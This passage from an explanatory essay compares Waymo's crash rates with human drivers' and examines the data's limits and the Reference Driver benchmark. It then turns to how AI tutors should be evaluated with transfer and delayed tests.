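| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
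|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to police, Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With injuries, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| With injuries, Waymo's figures in El Español | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The two sources agree closely on the relative reduction in injury crashes, but the rates Waymo reports are more than twice as high for both human drivers and its own cars. The sources cover different periods and cities, and they count crashes differently. For example, Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes they judged reportable, while Waymo's researchers have added estimates of unreported human crashes in earlier studies. Comparing Waymo's rate from one source with the human rate from the other would therefore be badly misleading. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) argues more broadly that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for judging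 companies' safety claims.

The mix of cities explains almost none of the 68% reduction. Over half of Waymo's miles in the study were in Phoenix, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of 67%. The mix of streets might explain more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody has published the mileage needed to adjust for this. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers match their human figures by vehicle type, road type and area.

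The reduction also varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure comes from only two crashes. IIHS is independent of Waymo but had to use the company's mileage data, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage.

Waymo's crash data is good evidence that its cars crash less than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, but weak evidence that they adapt to other drivers. The cars hit another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers do, which one would expect from a system that is never distracted, whether or not it adapts to others.

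Being hit from behind is more relevant to cooperation, since a car that brakes unexpectedly may cause such crashes. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the 95% interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), the Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 up to early October. A car waiting at a red light and one that has stopped for no clear reason both count as stopped, so this total doesn't show how often the Waymo's behaviour contributed.

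### What crash rates leave out

In the merge example, a car that always waits never crashes, so it would rank first by crash record, even though it may stop at the end of its lane and hold up everyone behind it. A 30-second stop with eight cars behind it delays their drivers by a total of four minutes. A crash rate would also leave out the school-bus violations that led to a Waymo recall, since the company knew of no collisions connected with them.

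Driving without passengers also exposes other people to the risk of a crash. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the share is half, Waymo drives two miles for every mile it carries someone. At the rates Teoh and colleagues found, that means 2.56 reportable crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, still well below the 4.06 for people driving themselves.

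In San Francisco, where Waymo's advantage was smaller, the same calculation gives 3.12 crashes for robotaxis against 2.40 for private cars, so replacing private cars with robotaxis could increase the total number of crashes. Injury crashes would still fall by about half. The calculation applies a recent share of empty miles to older crash rates. Waymo would compare better if its robotaxis replaced ordinary taxis, which also drive empty between passengers. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public.

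A fuller record would include how long other vehicles wait behind a self-driving car, how often other drivers brake hard because of it, and how often it needs help from a remote assistant. The car's sensors already observe much of this. Companies would have to publish these figures per mile, and the same figures for human drivers on the same streets, because people also block traffic.

### The Reference Driver

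The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", and Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to the benchmark in its headline. A stricter benchmark is what a careful and competent driver would have done in the same situation.

Waymo and Delft University of Technology built a computer model of such a driver, the Reference Driver (ReD), and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to Waymo (2026), the simulated driver estimates what other road users intend, updates those estimates as the situation changes, and brakes, swerves or does both. It can also act early to avoid a conflict. Engineers run it through the scenarios they use for the self-driving car and compare the results.

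In the model, drivers try to avoid surprise. A standard measure of surprise is -log p, where p is the probability the driver gave to what then happened. In the merge, a driver who thinks types Y and N are equally likely gives the other driver a 55% chance of holding his speed, and the surprise if that happens is 0.60. If the other driver has already eased off twice, the chance falls to 34% and the surprise rises to 1.09. A large surprise suggests that the driver has misread the situation and may need to react.

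ReD extends an earlier Waymo model, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver watching the conflict and mainly predicts when that driver would react. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested Waymo's system against NIEON in simulations of real fatal crashes. Across 16 conflicts, Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. The set of cases is small, and Waymo built both the system and NIEON.

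The main objection to ReD as an official standard is that a company that designs the benchmark for its own product can favour that product without meaning to, for example by giving the simulated driver slightly slow reactions. Waymo has released the research code and says it is working with regulators and standards organisations. The licence allows only non-commercial use, so academics can examine the model, but a rival would probably need permission to develop cars with it.

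Putting regulators in charge doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* examined two models connected with European approval rules. One did not behave like the competent and careful driver it was supposed to represent, and the other seemed overly careful. A benchmark that is too weak lets dangerous cars pass, while one that is too careful may push companies towards cars that wait whenever they are in doubt.

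Regulators should choose the standard, because it involves a judgement about how much risk the public will accept. Waymo could supply the model, provided that independent researchers check it against recordings of real near-crashes. Even then, ReD would cover only part of cooperation, since Waymo presents it as a benchmark for avoiding collisions. Judging whether a car merges considerately would require extending ReD to other interactions between road users, which Waymo says is possible.

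### Delayed tests and new problems

Like crash rates for cars, test scores for tutors can be misleading, because students may pass a test without having learned much. If a tutor explains 1/2 + 1/3 and then asks the same question, the student may simply remember 5/6. Suppose a student who hasn't learned the skill remembers the answer 80% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability that she knows the skill from 0.30 to only 0.33. A correct answer to a new question, which such a student would guess correctly 20% of the time, raises it to 0.66.

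A test of transfer uses problems that the student hasn't practised. Adding 3/4 and 1/6 shows whether she can use the method with other numbers. A question about how much cake is left after two people eat different fractions of it also shows whether she knows when to use the method. Someone other than the tutor's designers should write these questions, because an adaptive tutor can otherwise raise scores by giving extra practice on whatever the test contains.

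A delayed test shows whether the learning lasts. Standard knowledge tracing assumes that students never forget, so a tutor's estimates can't show this. Students should take the test without AI, weeks or months after the tutoring ends, on a date the researchers set in advance. In the LearnLM trial, the first question of the next unit was a new problem, but the trial lasted only seven weeks, so it provides little evidence of what students remembered the following term.

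Waiting also causes problems. Some students leave, and the comparison becomes unfair if more of the struggling ones leave one group than the other. Ordinary lessons may also help the weaker group catch up. If an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the end of a course shrinks to 0.1 by the following term, detecting it takes about 1,570 students in each group instead of about 390.
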